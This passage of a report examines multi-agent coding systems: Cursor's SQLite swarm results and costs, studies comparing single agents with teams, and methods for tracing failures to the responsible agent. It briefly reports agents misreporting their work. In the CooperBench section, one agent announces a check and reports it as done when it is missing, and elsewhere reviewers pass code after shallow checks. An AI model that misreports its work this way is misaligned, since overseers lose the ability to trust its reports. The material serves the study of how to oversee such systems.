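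### The two Grok runs

In the runs with Grok 4.5, which Lin describes in the most detail, the old swarm made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new swarm's pace, before the team paused it. Someone judging the swarms by their activity would have wrongly stopped the new one instead.

| Grok 4.5 | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 970 (calculated) |
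| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 in about two hours | fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | 54 | 9 |
| Score | paused before two hours | 80% at four hours |

The old run had more conflicts than commits. About a ninth of the conflicts were in a single file, which 1,173 agents worked on. The old run also produced 54 packages, including three for SQL, so the planners had evidently duplicated one another's work. The new swarm settled on nine packages early and never added another.

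Some of the drop in conflicts comes from making fewer commits. If the new swarm kept up its pace, it made about 1,900 commits in four hours. It had at most 1,000 conflicts, so at most about one for every two commits, compared with about one per commit in the old run. The rate therefore fell by at least about half, perhaps by much more, but Lin doesn't publish the exact number. The larger change is that the agents stopped making tens of thousands of commits that didn't advance the work.

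Lin also writes that the new system peaks at around 1,000 commits per second, compared with 1,000 per hour for the browser swarm. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* repeats this figure. The 1,000-per-second figure can't describe the new Grok run, which averaged about eight commits a minute, and even the old run averaged only nine or ten a second. Lin doesn't say where he measured it, but it may come from another project or from a test of the version-control system that Cursor built to replace Git.

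That version-control system may matter more for oversight than for speed. Every change passes through it, and the harness uses it to detect collisions and block commits to oversized files. A supervisor could also use it to hold back changes to sensitive code until a person has read them. Cursor lost a similar checkpoint when it removed the integrator from the browser swarm.

At eight commits a minute, a person who spent a minute on each could read one in eight while the agents worked. But a supervisor of the old run would have had plenty of warning from three numbers that can be followed without understanding any database code. Conflicts kept accelerating, the largest files kept growing, and the number of packages kept rising. The team paused the run before the two-hour mark, though Lin doesn't say which signs they acted on.

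### Where the money went

The new runs vary far more in cost than in score. Lin gives the highest and lowest of the four costs in his text, and The Decoder takes the other two from his chart.

| Planner | Worker | Cost | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | held-out suite |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | held-out suite |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | held-out suite |
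| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | held-out suite |
| Opus 4.8 alone | | $5,153 | informal |
| Fable 5 alone | | $20,057 | informal |

"Alone" apparently means that one model did both jobs, because Lin calls the result of the Opus run the swarm's output.

The GPT-5.5 run cost nearly eight times as much as the cheapest run. Its workers cost $9,373, which leaves $1,192 for the planners. In the cheapest run, the Composer workers cost $411 and the Opus planners cost $928. Planning cost about the same in both runs, and the workers account for 97% of the difference in total cost.

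The number of tokens mattered at least as much as their price in the cost gap between the GPT-5.5 workers and the Composer workers. The Decoder attributes the gap almost entirely to Composer's low price, but its own figures don't support that. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus hybrid used 2.6 billion. Lin says workers used over 90% of the tokens in most runs. If their share was 90% in both of these, the GPT-5.5 workers used 13.2 billion tokens at an average of 71 cents per million, and the Composer workers used 2.3 billion at 18 cents. The GPT-5.5 workers therefore used almost six times as many tokens, at about four times the price per token.

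It is unclear why the GPT-5.5 workers used so many. They may have been wordier, received vaguer tasks from their planners, or built more. Lin reports one run for each combination, so chance could also have contributed.

A fairer test of cheap workers would change only the workers. Comparisons with the two runs that used a single Anthropic model come close to this. Replacing Opus workers with Composer workers cut the cost from $5,153 to $1,339, and replacing Fable 5 workers with Composer workers cut it from $20,057 to $2,234. But Lin graded the two single-model runs only informally and draws no conclusions about their quality, so these comparisons don't establish whether the cheaper programs were as good.

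### A cheaper planner and a more expensive run

Both hybrids used the same worker model. The Fable planner cost slightly less than the Opus planner because it used less than half as many tokens, at about twice the price per token. But the whole run with the Fable planner cost $895 more than the one with the Opus planner.

The cost of a run is

(planner tokens × planner price) + (worker tokens × worker price).

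Planners use far fewer tokens than workers, so even a large saving on planning has little effect on the total cost. But a planner also influences how many tokens its workers use. The Fable planner cost less than $928, so its workers must have cost more than $1,306, over three times the $411 spent on workers in the other run. Lin confirms that the Fable planner's workers used several times as many tokens.

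One possible reason is that a shorter plan leaves more for the workers to figure out. If a task says only "add indexes", every worker has to read the surrounding code to learn what that involves, and some will guess wrong and start again. Spending another $100 on a detailed plan would lower the total cost if it saved the workers a quarter of their tokens. Another possible reason is that the Fable planner assigned more work, since its program had 9,908 lines of engine code compared with 4,645. With only one run of each, we can't distinguish between these explanations.

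Lin concludes that only a few moments in a large task need the most capable models, such as the first division of the goal and the main design decisions, and that cheaper models only have to follow instructions once a strong planner has removed the ambiguity. The results fit this but don't show that the planner has to be strong, because no run used Composer 2.5 as both planner and worker. The run that used Grok 4.5 in both roles reached 100%, as the others did, and cost less than the Fable hybrid. Lin says he would like to test every combination of planner and worker.

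Cursor also has a financial interest in the result. Composer 2.5 is its own model, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our cost-efficient frontier model". According to The Decoder, SpaceX recently bought Anysphere, Cursor's maker. The three cheapest runs all used a model from Cursor or its owner. The reported costs may still be right, but a buyer should want to see the experiment repeated with cheap models from other companies.

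### Reviewers that see different things

Lin's team tried several kinds of reviewer agent. Some received the worker's full transcript, some only its output, and some only the codebase. The team also used models with different training and personalities. Lin reports that no single kind of reviewer catches everything, but that they work well together if they miss different things.

This is probably because what a reviewer sees affects which problems it catches. A reviewer with the transcript can notice that a worker ignored a failing test, but the worker's justification may sway it. A reviewer that sees only the output avoids that risk, which is why Sumner kept the implementer's reasoning from his reviewers. A reviewer that starts from the codebase doesn't know what has just changed, so it is more likely to notice that two packages do the same job.

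Combining reviewers helps less when they miss the same errors, though. Suppose three reviewers each catch half of all errors. If their misses are independent, 12.5% of the errors get past all three. But if a tenth of the errors come from a sentence in the manual that every model misreads in the same way, all three reviewers miss those. Even if they catch the rest at the same rate as before, about 21% of all errors get through, and adding more reviewers can't bring this below 10%. Using different models helps to the extent that they misread different sentences. These numbers are invented, and Lin doesn't report how many errors each kind of reviewer caught.

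Lin suspects that the combined reviews did much to keep quality up, and writes that they cost far less than the work they check. Both claims are plausible, but the new swarm also had new prompts, design documents, a merging agent, a way to split large files and its own version control. He reports no run that leaves out one of these, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them caused the improvement.

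After each run, the team also read through the code and the record of the run. They looked for cheating and shortcuts, and confirmed that the agents had built the whole system evenly, not just the parts that the suite tests. This is a sensible addition to a held-out suite, but Lin doesn't say how long it took, how much of the code anyone read or whether the team found anything. The team could have read the new hybrid runs thoroughly in a few days, but only a sample of the old Grok run, which had 68,000 commits.

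### What a perfect score leaves out

According to SQLite's *About Sqllogictest*, the suite tests only whether the database engine computes the correct answer. It does not test speed, disk and memory use, transactions, or simultaneous use by several users.

To build the suite, SQLite's developers write scripts that create tables, fill them and generate thousands of queries from templates with random values. They run the queries on other databases, such as PostgreSQL or MySQL, and record the answers. As with the compilers in Carlini's project, nobody has to work out the right results by hand. Because many of the queries are similar, a score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the features work. One faulty feature can make a hundred thousand queries fail, and fixing it can raise the score suddenly, which probably explains some of the late jumps in Lin's runs.

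Every test script starts with an empty database, so a program that kept all its data in memory and lost it on closing could score 100%. Such a program would be useless as a database, for the same reason that the shop's account lock failed after a restart. There is no sign that Cursor's agents built one, but the score couldn't have ruled it out.

This suite of 7.2 million queries is only one of the four main sets of tests that SQLite's developers use. They describe others that simulate a full disk, a lack of memory and a power failure in the middle of a write. After a simulated crash, a test opens the database and checks that each change was either completed or fully undone. Another program feeds SQLite damaged files and strange queries, about a billion a day. All these tests have to pass before each release.

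Handling such failures takes extra code. SQLite had about 155,800 lines of C in 2023, excluding comments and blank lines, which is more than 30 times the 4,645 lines of engine code in the new Opus hybrid. Rust and C aren't directly comparable, and Lin doesn't define "engine code". Even so, 4,645 lines is fewer than six per page of the manual that the agents were supposed to implement in full. Part of the reduction in code that Lin presents as a success may come from omitting features that the suite doesn't test. His team's check for even construction is evidence against this, but he published no details of it.

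Another AI-written version of SQLite in Rust, unrelated to Cursor's, shows how bad an untested property can be. Vagabond Research's *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* measured the time taken to look up rows by their main identifier in a table of 100 rows. SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds and the copy took 1,815, about 20,000 times as long. The copy had 576,000 lines of code, used the correct file format and passed all its own tests, but bugs made every operation that searched for data extremely slow. Similarly, harshanu.space found that a single query was extremely slow in SQLite compiled with Carlini's compiler. A supervisor could find such a fault in minutes by timing a few queries.

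### The code that outsiders can read

Cursor published one of the programs with the post, as minisqlite. It comes from the run in which Opus 4.8 did everything, so it isn't among the programs Lin graded on the held-out suite. He writes that it looks great at first glance, but that the team hasn't analyzed it more deeply by hand.

*Cursor Rewrites SQLite* provides the most detailed outside description of this code. It reports about 200,000 lines of Rust, 14 packages and 5,650 tests. It also reports that the code lacks a command-line program, the C interface through which most software uses SQLite, and prepared statements, a standard way to run the same query many times with different values. The program can coordinate several users only within one process. It doesn't lock the database file against other processes, so two programs that open the same database could damage it.

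The commentary calls for some caution because it wrongly places the 70,000 merge conflicts in the browser project and reports no tests of its own. But the missing features are easy to check, and the commentary cites a discussion in the project's public issue tracker. SQLite's documentation covers all these features, so this run evidently didn't produce everything it describes. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* calls the result a research artifact and warns against using it in place of SQLite, and Lin doesn't claim otherwise.

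Anyone can run sqllogictest on minisqlite and get a real score to replace Cursor's informal grade. That score wouldn't confirm the ones in the experiment, which belong to programs that Cursor didn't release with the post. Releasing minisqlite instead of those programs also gives outsiders more code to read than necessary. At 400 lines an hour, its 200,000 lines would take 500 hours, while the engine code from the $1,339 run, the run that supports Lin's case for cheap workers, would take a day and a half.

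## Experiments that compare one agent with a team

None of the four large projects tested a single agent with the same model and budget, so their results don't show what the team added. Lin's SQLite experiment, for instance, compared one swarm with another. The missing comparison matters to a supervisor because a team costs more and is harder to follow. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, found that seven had a planner with workers, although Anthropic had cautioned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly be done in parallel than research does.

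### Five arrangements on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave the same tasks, tools and prompts to a single agent and to four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose outputs the system joins without comparing them;
- a planner with workers, in which the planner assigns work over several rounds and checks the results before combining them;
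- equal agents that exchange messages in rounds of debate until they agree;
- a hybrid, in which the workers have a planner but can also message one another.

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are sets of tasks graded in a fixed way. Two involve software. In SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix real bugs reported in open-source projects, and in Terminal-Bench they must complete tasks on the command line. The others cover financial analysis, web research, office work and crafting objects in the game Minecraft.

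Kim and colleagues matched the budgets by giving a team and a single agent the same limit on total steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. They write that total tokens were also equal, but this conflicts with their efficiency figures. The single agent and the planner with workers succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3% of the time), yet the single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams that did worse than the single agent did so despite using more tokens, and the teams that did better may owe part of their gain to the extra computing.

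| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Minecraft crafting | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| Independent agents | about 55% | 17.0% | 44.4% |
| Planner with workers | 63.1% | 28.2% | 50.6% |
| Equal agents in debate | 60.9% | 33.2% | 49.4% |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% | 51.1% |

Every kind of team did much better than the single agent at financial analysis and much worse at crafting. On SWE-bench Verified, no team beat the single agent. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored 34.4%, the planner with workers 27.8%, and independent agents 35.0%. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each of these two software benchmarks, so the result for any one model and arrangement is uncertain by about plus or minus 20 percentage points. Averaging over eight models reduces the uncertainty, but they all worked on the same 20 tasks. The software results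 are better evidence that teams brought no gain than that they did harm.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but their regression doesn't support it that well. The term for this rule combines the single agent's success with the number of agents, and it lost significance under both corrections they applied. The term that stayed significant only shows that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well on.

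### What has to happen in sequence

The results for finance and crafting differed because the financial tasks had more useful work to divide among agents. One agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third, and only the third did anything necessary.

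Sequential work also limits how much time a team can save. If a share s of a job must happen in sequence and n workers divide the rest equally, the job can go faster by at most a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a job takes one worker ten hours and 40% of it is sequential. Ten workers still need four hours for that part, plus 0.6 hours for the rest, so they finish 1/(0.4 + 0.6/10) = 2.2 times as fast. A hundred workers finish 2.5 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish in under four hours.

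The formula assumes that coordination takes no time. If the planner in this example spends six minutes on each worker, ten workers need 5.6 hours instead of 4.6, and twenty need 6.3. A team of eight would finish soonest. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. The match with the invented example is a coincidence, and tokens per agent don't measure whether the programs worked.

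How much of a job must be done in sequence also depends on how someone divides it. Carlini's sixteen agents were all stuck on the same kernel bug until he used GCC to split the task into many separate searches.

### Errors with and without a planner

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents, 7.8 among equal agents in debate, 5.1 in the hybrid, and 4.4 with a planner.

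These numbers are easy to misread as error rates. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so no team could have failed 17 times as often. The factors are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. If we count failed tasks instead, independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often as the single agent, and the planner with workers failed 53.7% of the time, or 1.01 times as often. (Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio.)

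The planner made the most difference to omissions, in which an agent fails to use a fact that the team has already established. Omission rates were 8.3% with a planner, 24.1% with independent agents, and between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents. Letting the workers message one another as well raised the rate of misunderstood messages, clashing assignments and similar failures from 1.8% with a planner alone to 12.4% in the hybrid.

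The independent agents did badly partly because Kim and colleagues designed that arrangement without any checking. Carlini's agents had no planner either, but they shared a repository, and a test could expose a bad change. The experiment by Kim and colleagues therefore supports having some check before the system combines the agents' work, but it doesn't establish that a planner has to do the checking.

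### Two agents and two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when agents have to coordinate with each other. The researchers wrote new features for 12 open-source libraries and paired them into 652 tasks. For each pair, they confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution that passes the tests for both. But the two features usually involve the same code, and in 77.3% of the tasks, their reference solutions conflict.

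Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works in its own copy of the code. It can message the other agent at any time, and the message enters the other's context when that agent takes its next step. When both have finished, the harness merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as different indentation, and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, one agent implements both features alone.

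Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent doing the work of both. They also report a smaller average drop, 30%, presumably because it covers all five models they tested, including two weaker ones with a smaller gap.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought its own feature, some of that fall would be expected, because more features had to work at once. A success rate of 68.6% for two features corresponds to about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were well below those figures, so the additional agents probably also interfered with each other.

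The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which significantly reduced merge conflicts but made no significant difference to success. Pairs that started with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others, and naming exact files and lines helped. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't settle what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their functions should use. The page and the password check in the web shop could fail in the same way.

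Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand to find the causes.

- In 42%, an agent had heard the other's plan and carried on as if that code wouldn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One announced a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the check was missing from the merged code.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down. One agent asked which approach the other preferred and never got an answer.

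Because the agents worked on separate copies, the other agent couldn't look in the code for the missing check and had to take the promise on trust. Agents in Cursor's and Carlini's projects merged their changes throughout, so they could have looked. CooperBench is hard by design, with overlapping features, no planner and no shared code before the end, so its 25% doesn't predict how systems with a planner and code shared throughout would do.

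### A main agent with subagents on whole programs

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) is the strongest test with newer models. The researchers used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to build entire programs, with either one agent or a main agent that could start as many as 20 subagents. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench, and graded every program on hidden tests. In NL2Repo, agents write a Python library from a written specification. In ProgramBench, they also get a working copy of the program they have to rebuild, which they can run without seeing its code.

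| Benchmark and model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost per task, one agent | Cost per task, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

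Subagents raised scores by 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The costs for the two later models use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they compare token use. The gains are uncertain because two runs of the same arrangement on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.5 of the 4.7 points come from a single program. Lyu and colleagues found that, at equal cost, the single agent did as well as the team or better.

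Dependencies between modules affected how much time the teams saved. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so modules that subagents write in parallel can pass as soon as they are written. After five minutes, the teams passed 47.2% of the tests and the single agents 16.9%. The teams finished in 19 minutes and the single agents in 27. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so nothing passes until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The main agent in a team typically wrote this file after 11.6 minutes, and an agent working alone after 9.0. The teams finished in 40 minutes and the single agents in 39.

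In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested teams on all 200 ProgramBench tasks using GPT-5.6 models. A lead agent gave work to four or five workers, each of which saw only its own subtask. The teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much. They also took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long when the lead waited for each worker, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long when it kept working. A lead that kept working and had few instructions often acted on partial results or ended the task before its workers had finished. The study didn't match budgets, so it can't show whether a single agent would have done as well with the same money.

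### Where the gain came from

Much of the benefit in Lyu and colleagues' runs came from extra checking, which doesn't require a team. They read 17 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone on hard tasks, and each run stopped right after one of the agent's own checks passed. For skeema, a database tool, those checks never connected to a database.

Lyu and colleagues then told the single agent to try out the original program's whole interface before writing any code, record the results and check them all again at the end. On the hard tasks, this instruction raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, while subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. On atlas, another database tool, the single agent went from passing 47% of the tests to 75%, and the team reached 77%. The instruction did little for the two later models, and it needs a working program to compare with.

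Samway and colleagues found that workers were most useful before anyone wrote code. A team whose workers only explored the original program and reported back, while the lead wrote and tested everything itself, scored as well as a team that delegated every stage, at half the cost. This would also suit a supervisor, because a single agent's transcript covers all the writing. On a benchmark that supplies the file layout in advance, however, delegating the writing helped most.

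Both studies cast doubt on Lin's conclusion that cheap workers are good enough once a strong planner has removed the ambiguity. Samway and colleagues paired a strong lead with workers running on Luna, a much cheaper model. When these workers served as explorers, the team achieved 47.5% of the gain from an all-strong team for 13.9% of its extra cost. When they wrote the code, the team scored below the strong agent working alone and cost more. With Luna subagents, Lyu and colleagues' teams also scored slightly below the single agent on both benchmarks. Cursor's Composer 2.5 may be a better worker than Luna, and Lin let his runs continue much longer, but he did not compare them with a single agent.

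The other reason to delegate is to keep contexts small, which doesn't require a team either. In runs of many hours, Lyu and colleagues took code from a single agent whose progress had slowed and tried three ways of continuing. They resumed the same session, restarted the agent with an empty context every three hours, or brought in a new team. After an hour, the restarted agent was ahead of the resumed one in all six comparisons. At equal cost, the new team did no better than the restarted agent.

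Extra reviewers may not be worthwhile either. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) found in *When Single Agent Is Enough* that one agent reviewed code about as well as a group of agents that each specialise in one aspect of quality, and sometimes better. This result doesn't count against Sumner's practice of keeping reviewers separate from the agent that wrote the code, because it concerns the number of reviewers.

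### Faults between the parts

Teams split their code into more files and wrote shorter functions than single agents did, which usually makes a program easier to maintain. On delta, a program that displays the differences between files, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team used 22 files. Delta was also the only one of three programs on which the team did clearly better at equal cost. But teams also wrote more code. In the long runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the typical program had 11,418 lines when a team wrote it and 4,193 when one agent did. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 29 hours to read the team's program and 10 to read the single agent's.

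The teams also broke working code more often. On solar, which rebuilds a compiler, the main agent added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break. Every import line contains such a string, so programs with imports stopped compiling. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and all passed. Lyu and colleagues identified 15 breaks in team runs where a change to shared code made it reject valid input. In 14 of them, the agent had tested its change, but not on any input the change affected. Single agents made such mistakes too, but two of 30 long team runs ended with a program that didn't build, and none of the 38 single-agent runs did.

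In an extra test, a team wrote an interpreter for the language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions are running, and no agent had the job of providing it. The missing access accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent's version passed. A supervisor could have caught the gap before any coding by asking, for each library, what it needed from the core and who would write that.

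### Stronger single agents

Teams may be only a temporary workaround if better models can do alone what used to take a team. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, the average gain from subagents shrank from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the newest model's greater persistence. Working alone, it ran for 67 minutes on average, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On atlas, it passed 88% of the tests alone, and subagents added only two points.

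The medians in the same study don't fit this trend. On those 16 tasks, the median gain rose from 4.9 points to 6.7, then fell to 3.1. On the ten that were also in the random sample, it rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4. The decline in the average therefore depends heavily on a few tasks, each run only one to three times.

A smaller test with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also suggests that strong models can still benefit from working in teams. On three hard programs, subagents raised the score by 12.6 to 18.6 points, at 2.6 to 5.2 times the cost. But part of the benefit was saved time. In six further pairs of runs on two of these programs, a single agent given four hours did about as well on average as a team given two hours, so a supervisor who can wait the extra two hours may not need a team.

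The results from Kim and colleagues and from CooperBench come from models that have since been surpassed, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the best in both, so the 45% rule and the 25% success rate are poor guides to what current models can do. The underlying difficulties are more likely to remain. Work that must be done in sequence limits any team, and in the Lua interpreter case a newer model left a gap between parts even with a main agent in charge.

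The largest teams in these experiments had about 20 agents, and the programs mostly ran to thousands or tens of thousands of lines. Cursor's browser was far larger, with 2,000 agents and more than a million lines of code. The experiments give good reason to try a single agent first on programs of the size they tested, but they don't show whether one agent could have written the browser.

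## Tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it

When a single agent writes a faulty program, the supervisor has one transcript to search. In a team, one agent may have set the task, another carried it out and a third approved the result, and the program can be wrong even if each agent did what it was asked to do.

### Passwords in the log

Suppose the owner of the web shop opens her server's log two months after the login went live and finds customers' passwords in it. She had told the system never to log them. The record of the run includes these steps:

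- Step 1: The owner states her three requirements.
- Step 3: The planner writes a task for the password check. It tells the worker to lock an account after five wrong passwords and to log every failed request in full, so that somebody can investigate problems later. It leaves out the rule against logging passwords.
- Step 9: A worker writes the code. A login request contains the password, so the log now does too.
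- Step 12: All the tests pass, including one that looks for failed requests in the log.
- Step 14: A reviewer agent compares the code with the task, finds that they match and approves it.

The owner can use the version history to trace the faulty line to the worker's commit, but the worker completed its task exactly as written. The planner left out the requirement at step 3, when it handed off the task. The planner's text doesn't look wrong by itself, so the owner can find the omission only by comparing the task with her own message.

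A different choice at any of three steps would have kept the passwords out of the log. The planner could have passed on the rule, the worker could have left out the passwords without being told, and the reviewer could have checked the code against the owner's message. If the owner blames the worker, she will probably add a rule about passwords to the workers' instructions, which won't help when a planner drops a different requirement. If she blames the planner or the reviewer, she is more likely to give the other agents her original message.

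### Fourteen types of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures by what went wrong. They collected records of 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts first studied 150 records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They had no predefined list of failures and grouped the ones they found into 14 types, a classification known as MAST.

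Three experts then labelled the same records separately, five at a time, and revised the definitions after discussing their disagreements. In the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They had spent about ten hours settling the definitions together, so newcomers would probably agree less. In a later round, on two systems that hadn't been used to develop the definitions, kappa was 0.79.

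OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. On a sample experts had also labelled, its labels agreed with theirs with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), breaking a requirement of the task (11.8%) |
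| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Wrong checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The share for each group here is the sum of the shares for its failure types. The shares for all 14 types add up to 100%, so they are evidently percentages of failures, not of runs. They are a poor guide to the planner trees of 2026 because they depend on which systems the researchers ran. ChatDev, MetaGPT and a system for solving mathematics problems supplied 83% of the records, mostly with models such as GPT-4o. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups, but 1.56 times as many in the third.

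Classifying a failure by type does not identify where it began. The leak in the web shop could count as a broken requirement, as information that one agent withheld from another, or as an incomplete check. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can look the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system lost it from the context.

Their observations about checking fit the web shop well, since its reviewer at step 14 did not compare the program with the overall goal. Many agents assigned to verify results did little more than check that the code compiled or look for leftover "to do" comments, even when prompted to be thorough. ChatDev's reviewers passed a chess program that compiled but had never been checked against the rules of chess. Adding a step that compared the program with the overall goal improved ChatDev's success rate by 15.6%.

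MAST leaves out many problems that developers report. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures reported in research papers and on GitHub into 65 types. Types with no counterpart in MAST account for 63% of the GitHub cases, though MAST draws finer distinctions between coordination failures.

### Which agent, and at which step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave blame an exact definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow from the correction. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

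Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts, and the agent that made it is the responsible agent.

By this definition, the planner caused the leak, because correcting step 3, 9 or 14 would have prevented it and step 3 came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching such errors, the blame moves to the step where that agent misses the error. The reviewer would be responsible if the owner had told it to check her requirements, but not if its job was only to compare the code with the task.

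Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. The agents' task was to answer questions that required searching the web and reading files, not to write software. Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, finding the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and settled those by discussion.

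The researchers then had language models, mainly GPT-4o, do the same job in three ways. A model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the agent, with 53.5% correct, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Going step by step was best for finding the step, but its 14.2% was barely above the roughly 12% expected from random guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the models found almost no decisive steps.

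The models did better at finding patterns across many runs. In the one system with enough runs to compare, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A supervisor with fifty failures to examine can therefore learn which agent needs work, even if individual diagnoses are unreliable.

### Accuracy in 2026

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result on Who&When among the 2026 studies considered here. Its method first works out which earlier steps' results each step used. It then lists suspicious steps, traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, and asks a model which correction would have made the run succeed. It found the responsible agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%.

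In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compared it with a second table at step 16, and the final answer, at step 19, was five films instead of six. The missing film was in the table from step 12, so the mistake was made in the comparison at step 16. Someone who read only the final answer couldn't have told whether the search or the comparison had failed.

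Newer models explain only part of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues gave three 2026 models the whole log at once, the models found the exact step in only 15% to 18% of cases. Repeatedly halving the log raised this to between 31% and 38%.

DeFA scored higher still on 300 runs from Who&When Pro, identifying the step that caused the failure in 80.3% of them. But these failures are easier to trace. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. Even a model that only read the whole log found about 70% of the errors.

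Failures in long runs remain hard to trace. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,140 failed runs. The decisive mistake typically came 48 steps before the end, and in more than a quarter of the runs it came over 100 steps before the end.

| Test | Failures | Right agent or role | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best methods of 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
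| Who&When, DeFA | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA | 300 with an inserted error | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, best method | 1,140 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Automatic tracing currently finds the exact step in about half of shorter natural failures and a quarter of long ones. Length may not explain the whole gap, because the LongRCA result comes from a different method and a cheap model. Cursor's browser swarm made 10 million tool calls in a week, far more than any run in these tests.

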